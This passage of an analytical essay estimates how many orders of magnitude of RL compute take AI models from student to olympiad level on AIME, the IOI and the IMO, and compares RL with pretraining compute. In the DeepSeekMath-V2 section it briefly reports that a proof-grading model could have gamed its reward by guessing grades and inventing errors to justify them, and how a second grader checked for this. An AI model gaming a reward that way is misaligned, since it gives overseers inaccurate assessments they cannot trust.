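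The Codeforces ratings therefore suggest that going from student to olympiad level in programming took one to three orders of magnitude more RL compute. Two data points are too few to narrow this range. A training curve for a single model with a fixed selection method would be far more informative.

### The informatics olympiad

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a programming contest for high-school students, with three problems on each of two days. OpenAI entered its model o1-ioi in the 2024 contest under the same rules as the human contestants, with ten hours for the six problems and up to 50 submissions per problem. The model scored 213 of 600 points, which put it in the 49th percentile. The gold medal cutoff was about 360.

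Here too, much of the score came from selection. The system wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask, grouped those that gave the same outputs on test inputs it had generated, and ranked the groups. Fifty programs chosen at random would have scored 156 on average. When OpenAI later raised the limit to 10,000 submissions per problem, the same model scored 362, just enough for gold, because its attempts included correct programs that the selection method had missed.

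After the contest, OpenAI ran o3 on the same problems. For each problem, o3 wrote 1,024 programs and submitted the 50 on which it had spent the most computation, staying within the human submission limit. It scored 395.64, above the gold cutoff. This was a later version of o3 than the one with the Codeforces rating, so the two results cannot be plotted on one curve.

The o1-ioi result helps place the upper anchor on Codeforces. With its full selection method, the system was rated 2,214, near the cutoff for the top 1% in *CodeElo*, and it finished close to the median contestant at the IOI. The top 1% on Codeforces is therefore roughly the level of an average IOI contestant, at least for this system. An IOI gold medallist would be a stricter anchor and increase the width.

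*LiveOIBench* (2025) compares more models with human contestants in informatics olympiads. GPT-5 reached the 82nd percentile on average, using fewer than 20,000 reasoning tokens. Among models with public weights, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B reached the 60th percentile, ByteDance's Seed-OSS the 54th and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B the 42nd. The models differ in their base models as well as in their amount of RL, so the gap of 40 percentile points between Qwen3-32B and GPT-5 can't be converted into a number of tenfold increases in RL compute.

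### AlphaProof: RL on machine-checked proofs

The fullest account of RL compute in olympiad mathematics is for Google DeepMind's AlphaProof. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes how AlphaProof learned to write proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a program can check every logical step. Unlike the usual reasoning model, AlphaProof doesn't write out a chain of thought. Its fairly small network, with 3 billion parameters, reads the current state of a proof, suggests the next steps and estimates how many remain. A search program tries the suggestions in Lean and extends the most promising ones, much as a chess program explores moves.

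Few problems exist in Lean, so the team first had a version of Gemini translate about 1 million ordinary problems into 80 million formal statements. RL then repeated the following cycle:

1. A scheduling program picks a statement and asks AlphaProof at random either to prove or to disprove it. A badly translated statement is still useful, because a disproof also teaches the network something.
2. AlphaProof searches until it finds a proof or disproof that Lean accepts, or until its search budget runs out.
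3. The network learns to imitate the steps in the successful proofs and disproofs. The team discards failed attempts.
4. The scheduler gives priority to statements that AlphaProof solves only some of the time. Each recent failure on a statement raises its next search budget by 17%, from 250 simulated steps up to a maximum of 16,000.

AlphaProof's growing budget partly solves a problem with DeepSeek's method, whose formula gives a model nothing to learn from when all 16 of its attempts fail. AlphaProof can search a difficult statement more deeply until it finds one proof to learn from.

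AlphaProof's main RL stage took about 80,000 TPU-days (TPUs are Google's own AI chips). DeepSeek-R1-Zero took about 4,200 GPU-days on chips with a similar top speed, so AlphaProof used roughly 19 times as much chip time. Translating the problems took another 100,000 TPU-days. Translation is not RL, but AlphaProof's RL depended on it, and including it would more than double the total.

Hubert and colleagues also plot AlphaProof's solve rate on unseen problems over the 80,000 TPU-days, with the search fixed at 4,000 simulated steps per problem. Measuring the width from student to olympiad level requires this kind of curve. The solve rate rises throughout, but they tabulate values only for the finished system. Even with a full table, student level would be hard to place on the curve, because a typical AIME entrant would solve almost none of the 258 past IMO problems in the main olympiad benchmark.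 The AlphaProof results therefore give a total for RL compute but no width.

### Extra training on each contest problem

AlphaProof's best scores also relied on RL after the main training. For a problem that search alone couldn't solve, Gemini generated hundreds of thousands of variants, such as simpler cases, generalisations and possible intermediate steps. A copy of AlphaProof then trained on these variants and the original problem. This method, called test-time RL, makes it hard to separate RL compute from test-time compute.

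| Average compute per problem | Method | Past IMO problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | Search | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours | Search | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days | Test-time RL | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days | Test-time RL | 58.3% | 56.1% |

On the IMO problems, AlphaProof's solve rate rises 25 percentage points over 5.6 orders of magnitude of compute per problem, or 4.5 points per tenfold increase. On AIME, o1 gained about 30 points from a tenfold increase in test-time compute. The systems are very different, but AlphaProof clearly gained much less from extra compute on olympiad problems than o1 did on AIME.

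The average combines very different results across subjects. At the highest budget, AlphaProof solved 75.7% of the number theory problems and 72.6% of the algebra problems, but only 20.3% of the combinatorics problems, Hubert and colleagues report in a supplement. It had solved 11.2% of the combinatorics problems with two TPU-minutes per problem, so 360,000 times as much compute added 9 percentage points. A width measured on olympiad problems would therefore depend heavily on the mix of subjects.

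Test-time RL on the IMO benchmark took 500 TPU-days for each of 258 problems, or about 129,000 TPU-days in total, which is more than the whole main RL stage. The 33.2% from a two-minute search is therefore a fairer measure of what the main training achieved than the 58.3% reached with test-time RL, which is not comparable with a model's score after ordinary RL.

AlphaProof relied on test-time RL at the 2024 IMO as well. It solved three of the six problems after two to three days of training on each, while human contestants have nine hours for the whole contest. One of the three was the hardest of the year, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, and neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Experts had translated the non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. For problems that asked for an answer as well as a proof, Gemini proposed 500 candidate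 answers, and AlphaProof disproved most of the wrong ones on two of the three problems it solved.

The combined score was 28 of 42, one point below the gold cutoff. Google DeepMind (2024) announced it as the first silver-medal performance by AI at the IMO.

### Gold in 2025, full marks in 2026

A year later, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 points, exactly the gold cutoff (Chen, 2026, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*). Neither company has published how much RL compute it used or a curve showing how its model's score rose to that level.

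DeepSeek has published much more about its gold-level model. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) explain why the RL that works for AIME isn't enough for the IMO. That RL rewards a correct final number even if the reasoning is faulty, and many olympiad problems ask for a proof instead of a number. The team therefore trained a language model to grade proofs, using mathematicians' grades as examples. A proof earns 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor gaps and 0 if it has a fatal error.

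The grader could have earned its reward by guessing the right grade and inventing an error to justify it. To prevent this, the team trained another grader to check whether the reported errors were real. The average quality of the first grader's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1, with no loss of accuracy in its grades. The team then used these graders to train the model that writes the proofs. The proof's grade counted for 76% of the model's reward, and the remaining 24% depended on how accurately the model assessed its own proof.

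Training on proofs makes RL compute harder to compare with an AIME run. A program can check a numerical answer with almost no compute, but grading a proof requires a language model to read and analyse it. A run that trained on proofs could therefore use much more compute per attempt than R1-Zero did, even if the attempts were equally long.

DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO, earning 83.3% of the points, again equal to the gold cutoff. DeepSeek's own experts graded the proofs. On the 2024 Putnam it scored 118 of 120, while the best human scored 90. These scores required a lot of test-time compute. For each problem, the model began with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each. It could then go through up to 16 rounds of revision with 512 new proofs per round, for a total of more than 8,000 proofs.

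The method is open, but Shao and colleagues don't report the RL compute or any scores from during training. Their curve of proof quality against the number of revisions shows the effect of test-time compute on a finished model, so it cannot be used to estimate a width for RL.

In July 2026 two Chinese companies announced perfect scores at that year's IMO in Shanghai. The systems were Huawei's Celia and dots-note-3.0 from Xiaohongshu, the company behind the app RedNote. According to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026), the companies received the problems only after the human contestants had finished and had to submit their solutions by a deadline. Xiaohongshu said the rules banned human help during the test and that solutions went to the IMO organisers for grading. Seven of the 666 human contestants got full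 marks.

Deedy Das of the investment firm Menlo Ventures then gave the same problems to systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and reported 42 points for all four. The test was informal, but it suggests that several developers' systems could earn full marks. None of these announcements included a figure for RL compute.

| System | Contest | Score | Gold cutoff | RL compute disclosed |
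|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | IOI 2024 | 213 of 600 | about 360 | no |
| o3 | IOI 2024, after the event | 395.64 of 600 | about 360 | no |
| AlphaProof with AlphaGeometry 2 | IMO 2024 | 28 of 42 | 29 | 80,000 TPU-days for AlphaProof's main RL |
| Google DeepMind and OpenAI models | IMO 2025 | 35 of 42 | 35 | no |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | IMO 2025, after the event | 5 of 6 problems | 35 of 42 points | no |
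| Celia and dots-note-3.0 | IMO 2026 | 42 of 42 | 29 | no |

### What a final score can show

A final score shows that a system had reached a level by a certain date, but not how quickly its score rose with compute. If two models both score 35 at the IMO, one may have needed a 100-fold increase in RL compute to get there from student level and the other a 100,000-fold increase. Disclosing the total RL compute would help a little, because a model that finishes above the upper anchor must have crossed it with no more than that total. The compute at which it passed the lower anchor would still be unknown.

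With an estimate of how fast RL compute grew, a result's date can give a rough upper limit on the RL compute behind it. Ord estimated in October 2025 that developers had by then increased RL compute about a millionfold. If that increase is counted from the earliest o1 point on OpenAI's launch chart, where the model scored about 26% on AIME, the systems that reached IMO gold in July 2025 would be at most six orders of magnitude above that point. The chart's last o3 point, at 88% on AIME, is four orders above it, which would leave at most two between a strong olympiad qualifier's AIME score and a gold medal.

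That limit is only as reliable as Ord's estimate, and it depends on attributing the whole improvement to RL compute. Better base models, rewards for proofs and larger searches at test time must all have contributed. If those had stayed the same, RL alone might have needed more than two further orders of magnitude of compute to reach gold, or might never have reached it.

The best systems are now above the upper anchor in both subjects. Several models exceed 13 out of 15 on AIME, o3 passed the top 1% on Codeforces by early 2025, and the 2026 IMO results of 42 points are 13 above the gold cutoff. Since 42 is the maximum score, the IMO now has the same limitation as AIME. New widths for olympiad mathematics will have to come from weaker models or from earlier checkpoints that developers have not yet made public.

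## Comparison with pretraining, counting RL compute alone and total compute

On OpenAI's launch chart, 3.4 orders of magnitude more RL compute takes a model across the human band on AIME, from 5 problems to 13. To judge whether that is a lot, we need to know how much pretraining compute the same improvement takes. This is hard to measure because models without RL on reasoning mostly scored near the bottom on contest tests, and those that did better usually had better training data as well as more compute.

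### MATH before reasoning models

The most useful older scores come from Google's PaLM models. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) tested three sizes of PaLM on MATH. They then trained each model further on mathematical web pages and scientific papers to produce the Minerva models.

If all three PaLM models were trained on the same amount of text, their pretraining compute is proportional to their size, and the largest used 63 times as much as the smallest (1.8 orders of magnitude).

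| Parameters | PaLM | Minerva | Minerva, most common of many answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |
| Points per tenfold increase | 4 | 11 | 14 |

PaLM's slope of 4 points per tenfold increase in compute is low because its scores are on the flat bottom of the S-curve. Minerva's slope of 11 points is a better guide, but it probably understates the effect of compute because the largest model got the least continued training. The 540-billion-parameter model was trained on 26 billion tokens in that stage, the 62-billion model on 109 billion, and the smallest on 164 billion. Between the two smaller models the slope is 16 points, about the same as the 15 to 17 in OpenAI's charts for RL on AIME.

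None of these models came near the human anchors on MATH, roughly 65% to 75% for a university student and 90% for an olympiad contestant. At 11 points per tenfold increase in compute, the largest Minerva model would need another 5 orders of magnitude to reach 90% with a single answer per problem. Later models needed far less, so this extrapolation was about as misleading as the forecast of 10³⁵ parameters that Hendrycks and colleagues made from even lower scores.

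The main reason is data. The smallest Minerva model scored higher than the largest PaLM model, which has 63 times as many parameters, so a modest amount of mathematical text raised the score more than 1.8 orders of magnitude of ordinary pretraining. Meta's models show how unreliable slopes between neighbouring sizes can be. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that the second-generation model with 34 billion parameters scored 6.2% on MATH, less than the 7.1% of the first-generation model with 33 billion. Doubling the second-generation model's size to 70 billion raised its score to 13.5%, which would be a gain of 23 points per tenfold increase in size.

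Developers have since added much more mathematics, code and worked reasoning to the later stages of pretraining, which makes it harder to relate scores to compute across models. DeepSeek-V3-Base scored 15.6% on the 2024 AIME before RL, after about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of pretraining. GPT-4o scored 9.3%, although Epoch AI estimates that its training took between 1 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 3 to 17 times as much. Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base, which has 14 billion parameters, scored 14.3%. Differences in data and testing between developers can outweigh a tenfold difference in compute.

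### GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 on AIME

Comparing models from the same company removes some of these differences. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) presents GPT-4.5 as an example of scaling up unsupervised learning and notes that the model answers without thinking first. GPT-4.5 scored 36.7% on the 2024 AIME, 27.4 percentage points more than GPT-4o.

OpenAI hasn't published the training compute of GPT-4o or GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 processors for 90 to 165 days. The geometric means of these ranges are about 63,000 processors and 122 days, which give 185 million processor-hours. If each processor ran at 40% of a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, training used 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The middle of the range for GPT-4o is 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the best estimate is that GPT-4.5 used 12 times as much compute, a difference of 1.08 orders of magnitude.

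An independent estimate gives nearly the same result. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow estimates GPT-4's pretraining compute at 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and assumes GPT-4.5 used ten times as much.

The table below shows how the width depends on this ratio. Its first and third rows use the most extreme combinations of the endpoints of Epoch AI's ranges, so the true value is probably well between those rows.

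| Assumption | Compute ratio | Points per tenfold | Human band, straight line | Human band, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest GPT-4.5, largest GPT-4o | 2.5 | 69 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Best estimate | 12 | 25 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Largest GPT-4.5, smallest GPT-4o | 57 | 16 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| RL, OpenAI's two charts | not applicable | 15 to 17 | 3.2 to 3.4 | 3.4 to 3.7 |

On the best estimate, a model crosses the human range with about 2 orders of magnitude more pretraining compute, or about 3.4 orders of magnitude more RL compute. Even with the largest plausible ratio, pretraining needs no more orders of magnitude than RL. So if we compare each stage's own compute, the AIME results don't support the idea that RL crosses the human range in fewer orders of magnitude than pretraining, and RL probably needs more.

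The pretraining width looks too small, partly because GPT-4.5 differed from GPT-4o in more than size. OpenAI also credits improvements in architecture, optimization and post-training, and it trained the model partly on data derived from smaller models. tmychow assumes that developers get four times as much out of the same compute each year. At that rate, if GPT-4.5's design was half a year newer than GPT-4o's, the model had about 24 times the effective compute, which lowers the slope to 20 points and widens the human band to 2.7 orders of magnitude.

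Second, almost the entire band is extrapolated. GPT-4.5's 36.7% equals 5.5 problems out of 15, just past the lower anchor. To reach 13 problems at the same rate, it would need 30 to 90 times as much pretraining compute, or roughly 10²⁸ FLOP. A model that answers without long working may level off before that, and two scores aren't enough to tell where.

Some evidence suggests that GPT-4.5 was not an outlier. tmychow treated Meta's eight text-only Llama 3 models, with 1 to 405 billion parameters, as a natural experiment, because Meta released them within eight months and their training methods should be similar. A trend in pretraining compute fitted to those models roughly matched GPT-4.5's benchmark results or slightly underestimated them. This supports the claim that pretraining still worked at that scale, but it is weaker evidence for the slope on AIME, where most of the Llama models would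 have scored near zero.

### Varying both stages at once

To see how pretraining changes what RL achieves, researchers have to train many base models and run RL on each, since comparisons between finished models can't show this. Shen, Li and colleagues did this with small models in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, published in July 2026. They used chess because training takes little compute and a program can check every move.

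Their pipeline follows the usual order for reasoning models:

1. They pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, to predict the next move in human games from the website Lichess. The games contained up to 54 billion tokens.
2. They fine-tuned the models on artificial reasoning traces, which list several possible continuations of a game before choosing one.
3. They ran RL on chess puzzles. A model earned a reward of 1 if every move in its solution was correct and 0 otherwise.

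For the last stage they chose four sizes, from 20 to 680 million parameters, and started RL from 8 to 11 pretraining checkpoints of each. This gave 36 combinations of pretraining and RL. Most runs were too short to level off, so the team fitted a straight line to each and then asked which features of the base model predicted the line. The result is a joint law for both stages:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log10 C − 20)

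- R is the share of puzzles of medium difficulty that the model solves in one attempt.
- L is the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the base model predicts the next move in games it hasn't seen.
- N is the number of parameters and T the number of pretraining tokens.
- C is the RL compute in FLOP. The 20 appears because the team measures every line's height at 10²⁰ FLOP.

The function f sets the height of the line and g sets its slope. Models with a lower pretraining loss scored higher after the same amount of RL. The rank correlation between loss and score was −0.93 at small amounts of RL compute and −0.99 at large ones, so the ranking of the models by score followed their pretraining loss more closely with more RL.

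The gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute depended mainly on how much data the base model was pretrained on. When the team left out one model size at a time and refitted the law, ten times as many pretraining tokens raised that gain by between 1.6 and 1.9 points, while a tenfold larger model raised it by between 0.4 and 1.4 points.

The width in RL compute, meaning the number of orders of magnitude needed to move between two fixed scores, is the difference between the scores divided by g(N, T). This width depends on the base model because g changes with pretraining. A base model pretrained on more data needs fewer orders of magnitude of RL compute for the same increase in score.

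The estimated ceilings for the 20-million-parameter models also depended on how long the team had pretrained them, ranging from 12% to 47%. If the upper anchor were 40%, some of these base models would have a finite width and others would never reach the anchor.

Part of the difference in slope may come from where each model was on its S-curve. A well-pretrained model that is already in the steep middle will show a steeper line over the same range of compute. The effect reversed on the easiest puzzles, where the largest models had low slopes because they were close to the maximum score. This explanation fits the ScaleRL experiments, in which a better base model barely changed the width of a run's climb. Better pretraining narrows the range of RL compute between two fixed human scores, even if it leaves the shape of the model's climb unchanged.

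The team also tested the law on language by pretraining a 1-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens, 70% of them mathematical web text. They saved 14 checkpoints between 10 and 200 billion tokens, fine-tuned each on worked solutions, and then ran up to 3,000 steps of RL on about 25,000 mathematics problems. Checkpoints with a lower loss again performed better after RL, and those with more pretraining again improved faster. The team considers this early evidence because they tested only one model size.

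It is unclear how far the chess law extends. Its predictions were within about 2 points for a single run left out of the fit, but off by about 5 points when all runs of the largest size were left out. Total compute per run ranged from 10¹⁷ to 10²¹ FLOP, and GPT-4o used at least 10,000 times as much as the largest run. Extra data also helps more in chess than in ordinary text. In the standard formula for pretraining loss, the term that depends on data falls as the number of tokens raised to the power −0.68 for chess, compared with about −0.28 for language.

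### Is a millionfold rise in RL worth a hundredfold rise in pretraining?

The best-known exchange rate between the two kinds of compute is much less favourable to RL than the AIME slopes above. Ord estimates that RL compute has to rise by a factor of about 1,000,000 to bring the same improvement as a 100-fold rise in pretraining compute, which is roughly what separated each GPT model from the next, up to GPT-4. The estimate has two links:

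- A 100-fold rise in pretraining is worth a 1,000-fold rise in test-time compute. Ord takes this from Jones (2021) and from Epoch AI.
- A given gain takes twice as many orders of magnitude of RL compute as of test-time compute. This comes from the two panels of OpenAI's o1 chart.

A 1,000-fold increase in test-time compute corresponds to a million-fold increase in RL compute. A tenfold increase in pretraining compute corresponds to a 1,000-fold increase in RL compute.

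The second link holds up fairly well for OpenAI's own models, but the final figure is very sensitive to it. In the o1 chart, scores rise by about 30 points per tenfold increase in test-time compute and 16.5 points per tenfold increase in RL compute. The ratio is therefore 1.8 instead of 2, which lowers the millionfold figure to about 300,000. With R1-Zero's slope of 20 points, the ratio is 1.5 and the figure is 30,000. Cheng and colleagues' two runs on the 2024 AIME, with slopes of 13 and 22 points, would give about 8 million and 13,000. These last three figures only illustrate the sensitivity, because they combine one model's RL slope with another's test-time slope.

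The first link is harder to defend on AIME. If pretraining adds 25 points per tenfold increase in compute, a 100-fold increase adds about 50 points. On the o1 chart, test-time compute has to rise 50- to 200-fold to add as much, depending on whether we use the straight line or log-odds. Ord's figure of 1,000-fold would be right if GPT-4.5 had used only 4 to 7 times as much compute as GPT-4o. Epoch AI's ranges don't rule that out, but the best estimate is 12 times.

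We can also skip test-time compute and compare pretraining with RL directly.

| Method | RL increase worth a 100-fold rise in pretraining |
|---|---|
| Ord's two links | 1,000,000 |
| GPT-4.5 and OpenAI's RL charts, log-odds | 17,000 to 49,000 |
| GPT-4.5 and OpenAI's RL charts, straight line | 1,200 to 1,900 |

All three estimates imply that RL compute must increase by more orders of magnitude than pretraining compute, but they disagree on how many more. I find the direct comparison more convincing for AIME because it has fewer steps, though it depends on one pair of models and one exam. Ord's figure is also meant to describe a general improvement like that between GPT generations, and AIME is the kind of test on which RL does best. OpenAI's o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, scored 87.3% on the 2024 AIME, 50 points above GPT-4.5. On a multilingual test of general knowledge, it scored 81.1%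 and GPT-4.5 scored 85.1%. It isn't obvious that any amount of RL on mathematics is equivalent to the pretraining behind GPT-4.5's general knowledge score.

According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute once reasoning models arrived. But at Ord's exchange rate, tripling RL compute would be worth only a 1.4-fold rise in pretraining compute. The direct comparison on AIME falls between the two, at a 1.6- to 2.0-fold rise.

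Epoch AI also estimates that the new techniques let a developer cut pretraining compute by about a factor of ten without losing performance. In its example, spending $2 million on post-training makes $20 million of pretraining perform as well as $200 million. Epoch AI describes the factor as rough, based on limited data, and dependent on the benchmark.

This second estimate is compatible with Ord's exchange rate because it measures the total gain from introducing RL, starting from almost zero compute, while Ord's rate measures the gain from each further multiplication of RL compute. A model can benefit greatly from its first million dollars of RL and still improve slowly with each tenfold increase after that. The tripling claim does conflict with Ord's rate, and neither side has much data to settle the disagreement. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, a reply to Ord,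 calls the data on RL scaling thin.

### Counting total compute

So far each stage has had its own axis. But a developer pays for both, and most of the compute behind a reasoning model has usually been spent before RL starts. Let P be the pretraining compute, and R_low and R_high the RL compute at which the model reaches the lower and upper anchors. The width in total training compute is

W_total = log10( (P + R_high) / (P + R_low) )

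If RL is small compared with P, the numerator and denominator of the fraction are both close to P, so W_total is close to zero however many orders of magnitude RL has covered. In the clearest case, R1-Zero, RL took about 10²³ FLOP as estimated from GPU-hours, less than 4% of the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train its base model. Raising its AIME score from 15.6% to 77.9% therefore added 0.016 orders of magnitude to total compute, or 0.001 with the lower estimate of 10²² FLOP from counting tokens.

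The next table applies the formula to the 3.4 orders of magnitude of RL compute between the human anchors on OpenAI's launch chart. OpenAI hasn't disclosed R_high, so each row assumes a different value.

| RL compute at the upper anchor, relative to pretraining | Width in RL compute | Width in total compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.4 | 0.004 |
| 10% | 3.4 | 0.04 |
| Equal | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| 10 times | 3.4 | 1.0 |
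| 100 times | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 times | 3.4 | 2.9 |

Measured by total compute, RL crosses the human band in far fewer orders of magnitude than pretraining, which needs about 1.6 to 2.1. This advantage disappears only if RL compute at the upper anchor is at least 40 times pretraining compute. The ratio for OpenAI's models was far lower in early 2025.

OpenAI's models show the same thing without a fitted slope. Epoch AI presumes that the company built its early reasoning models on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and assumes that the extra training took 1% to 30% of the base model's compute. Even if o3-mini was built on GPT-4o, with the base model's compute at the top of its estimated range and the full 30% added, it would have used 6.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total. That is a quarter of the best estimate for GPT-4.5, which scored 50 points lower than o3-mini on AIME. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 also outperforms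 GPT-4.5 on many tasks and very likely used less compute in its final training run.

A small W_total does not imply a steep scaling law. R1-Zero gained 62 points in 0.016 orders of magnitude, a rate of nearly 4,000 points per tenfold increase in total compute, which can't continue. The rate is so high because pretraining that DeepSeek had already done makes up almost all of the total compute. The formula also holds the base model fixed. A developer could make P smaller, but Shen and colleagues' results suggest that scores would then start lower and rise more slowly during RL. W_total also leaves out test-time compute, which is much higher for o3-mini than for a model that answers immediately.

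### The price of the next tenfold increase

Scaling up RL added little to total compute as long as RL compute was small relative to pretraining. Ord illustrates this with o1 and o3. If o1's total compute was 1.01 times its pretraining compute and o3's was 1.1 times, the tenfold increase in RL between them raised the total by 9%.

Each tenfold increase in RL compute raises total compute by a larger factor as RL catches up with pretraining. In July 2025, xAI launched Grok 4 with a chart of its pretraining and RL compute, which Ord takes as a sign that the two had become about equal. If each used an amount P, then ten times as much RL would raise total compute from 2P to 11P, a factor of 5.5.

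| RL compute before the increase, relative to pretraining | Factor by which total compute grows when RL grows tenfold | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09 | 0.04 |
| 10% | 1.8 | 0.26 |
| Equal | 5.5 | 0.74 |
| 10 times | 9.2 | 0.96 |

On OpenAI's slopes, the compute increase in each row adds the same 15 to 17 points on AIME, as long as the score is still on the straight part of the curve. The increase in total compute needed for those points grows from almost nothing in the first row to nearly tenfold in the last. If the increase in the last row went into pretraining instead, it would add about 25 points at GPT-4.5's rate.

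By Ord's estimate, the millionfold rise in RL compute up to October 2025 had at most doubled total training compute. A second millionfold rise would multiply the total by about a million. For Grok 4, which xAI trained on 200,000 processors, that would mean replacing each processor with five data centres the size of the original. Ord concludes that RL could not be scaled cheaply for much longer, with perhaps one more tenfold increase to come. Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not yet using quite as much compute for RL as for pretraining at that time.

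It doesn't follow that developers should stop well short of equal spending. Suppose the score rises by a points for each tenfold increase in pretraining and b points for each tenfold increase in RL, and the total P + R is fixed. The last unit of compute adds an amount proportional to a / P if it goes to pretraining and b / R if it goes to RL. The best division makes these equal, which gives

best RL share = R / (P + R) = b / (a + b)

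With Ord's exchange rate, a is three times b, and the best share for RL is 25% of all training compute. With the slopes from GPT-4.5 and OpenAI's RL charts, it is between 30% and 39%. If tripling either stage is equally useful, as Epoch AI suggests, it is 50%. Even the lowest of these is many times RL's share in most early reasoning models. The calculation is crude, because it assumes that the gains from the two stages add up and that both slopes stay constant.

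Shen and colleagues searched for the best division of compute in chess and found similar shares. According to their fitted law, the best RL share rises from about 20% at the budget where the 50-million-parameter model is the best choice to about 28% where the 680-million model is. In the measured runs of the 20-million model alone, it rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. At small budgets the base model was weak, and extra RL couldn't make up for the missing pretraining. At larger budgets, additional pretraining helped less, so the best division gave RL a larger share. The simple formula above can't reproduce this rise because it keeps both slopes constant. Missing the best division by several percentage points barely lowers the score.

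### Disclosed RL shares

Few developers have published enough to calculate RL's share of compute. For each model, the table gives RL compute relative to its base model's pretraining compute, and the orders of magnitude that RL added to the total.

| Model | RL compute relative to pretraining | Added to total compute, orders of magnitude | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | under 0.01% | under 0.0001 | Epoch AI, from disclosed steps |
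| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | about 0.4% | 0.002 | Epoch AI, from disclosed GPU-hours |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 0.3% to 4% | 0.001 to 0.016 | disclosed steps and GPU-hours |
| OpenAI's early reasoning models | 1% to 30% | 0.004 to 0.11 | Epoch AI's assumption |
| Grok 4 | about 100% | 0.3 | Ord's reading of xAI's chart |

Epoch AI's earlier estimate of about 20% for DeepSeek-R1, made before DeepSeek disclosed its batch size, was more than five times too high. The models in the first two rows were trained on reasoning traces from other models, and their figures exclude the RL compute used to train those other models.

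The 2026 reports from Meta, Microsoft AI and the Ring-Zero team don't disclose enough to add a row.

A disclosed RL share depends on whether compute is measured in processor time or operations. R1-Zero's share is about 4% by processor time but only 0.3% by the operations its tokens required. If the bars in xAI's chart stand for processor time and its RL ran at a tenth of the efficiency of pretraining, equal bars would mean that RL used a tenth as many operations as pretraining. Processor time is the right unit for estimating the cost of the next tenfold increase, while FLOP is the right unit for comparing how much a model learns in each stage from a given amount of computation. Wilhelm and Kao recommend that developers report the total and how it divides among writing attempts, updating the model and grading, which would remove much of this ambiguity.

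RL's share of total compute also determines how fast a developer can increase RL compute. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that RL compute was growing tenfold every three to five months, while the compute of the largest training runs grew about fourfold per year. At tenfold every four months, an increase of 3.4 orders of magnitude takes about 14 months. Once RL makes up a large part of the total, it can't grow much faster than the total does, and at fourfold per year the same increase takes between five and six years. Epoch AI expected RL growth to slow to this rate by 2026.

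## Longer answers and abilities the base model already had

Answers usually get longer during RL, and a model that writes more working scores higher even without further training. The base model may also have been able to solve many of the test problems before RL, but too rarely for a single attempt to show it. Every width so far treats the whole rise in a model's score as a result of RL compute, so both effects bear on what the 3.4 orders of magnitude on OpenAI's launch chart measure.

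### What longer answers add

The two panels of OpenAI's o1 chart use the same exam and the same vertical axis, so their slopes are comparable. Ord reads the test-time panel as showing scores rising from about 20% to 80% with a 100-fold increase in test-time compute, or 30 points per tenfold increase. That is almost twice the slope of the training panel. At this rate, crossing the human band on AIME takes 1.8 orders of magnitude more test-time compute, compared with 3.2 for RL compute. Ord finds the same rise from 20% to 80% over a 100-fold increase for Anthropic's first reasoning model on another AIME-style test, and for several OpenAI models on the ARC-AGI puzzles. Some other models level off below 80% regardless of how much test-time compute they use.

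A straight line in the test-time panel is weak evidence that o1 uses its extra time well, because repeated sampling produces a similar line, as Forethought points out. A steeper slope or a higher plateau than repeated sampling would be better evidence, but OpenAI didn't plot repeated sampling alongside o1.

Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* separates the effect of RL from that of longer answers by comparing Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5, which Ord assumes was its starting point. Sonnet 3.7 can think for different lengths of time, so its scores form a line when plotted against the logarithm of answer length. Sonnet 3.5 is a single point slightly below that line. The vertical gap between the point and the line is the gain from RL at equal answer length, and the rest of the improvement comes from longer answers.

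| Test | Points gained at equal length | Points gained from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On MATH, the longest answers were about 30 times as long as the older model's. Two Epoch AI researchers, Anson Ho and Arden Berg, had earlier attributed about half of the gain to RL itself, based on Sonnet 3.7's scores with thinking switched off. But even in that mode, Sonnet 3.7's answers were about twice as long as the older model's, so longer answers accounted for part of the gain attributed to RL.

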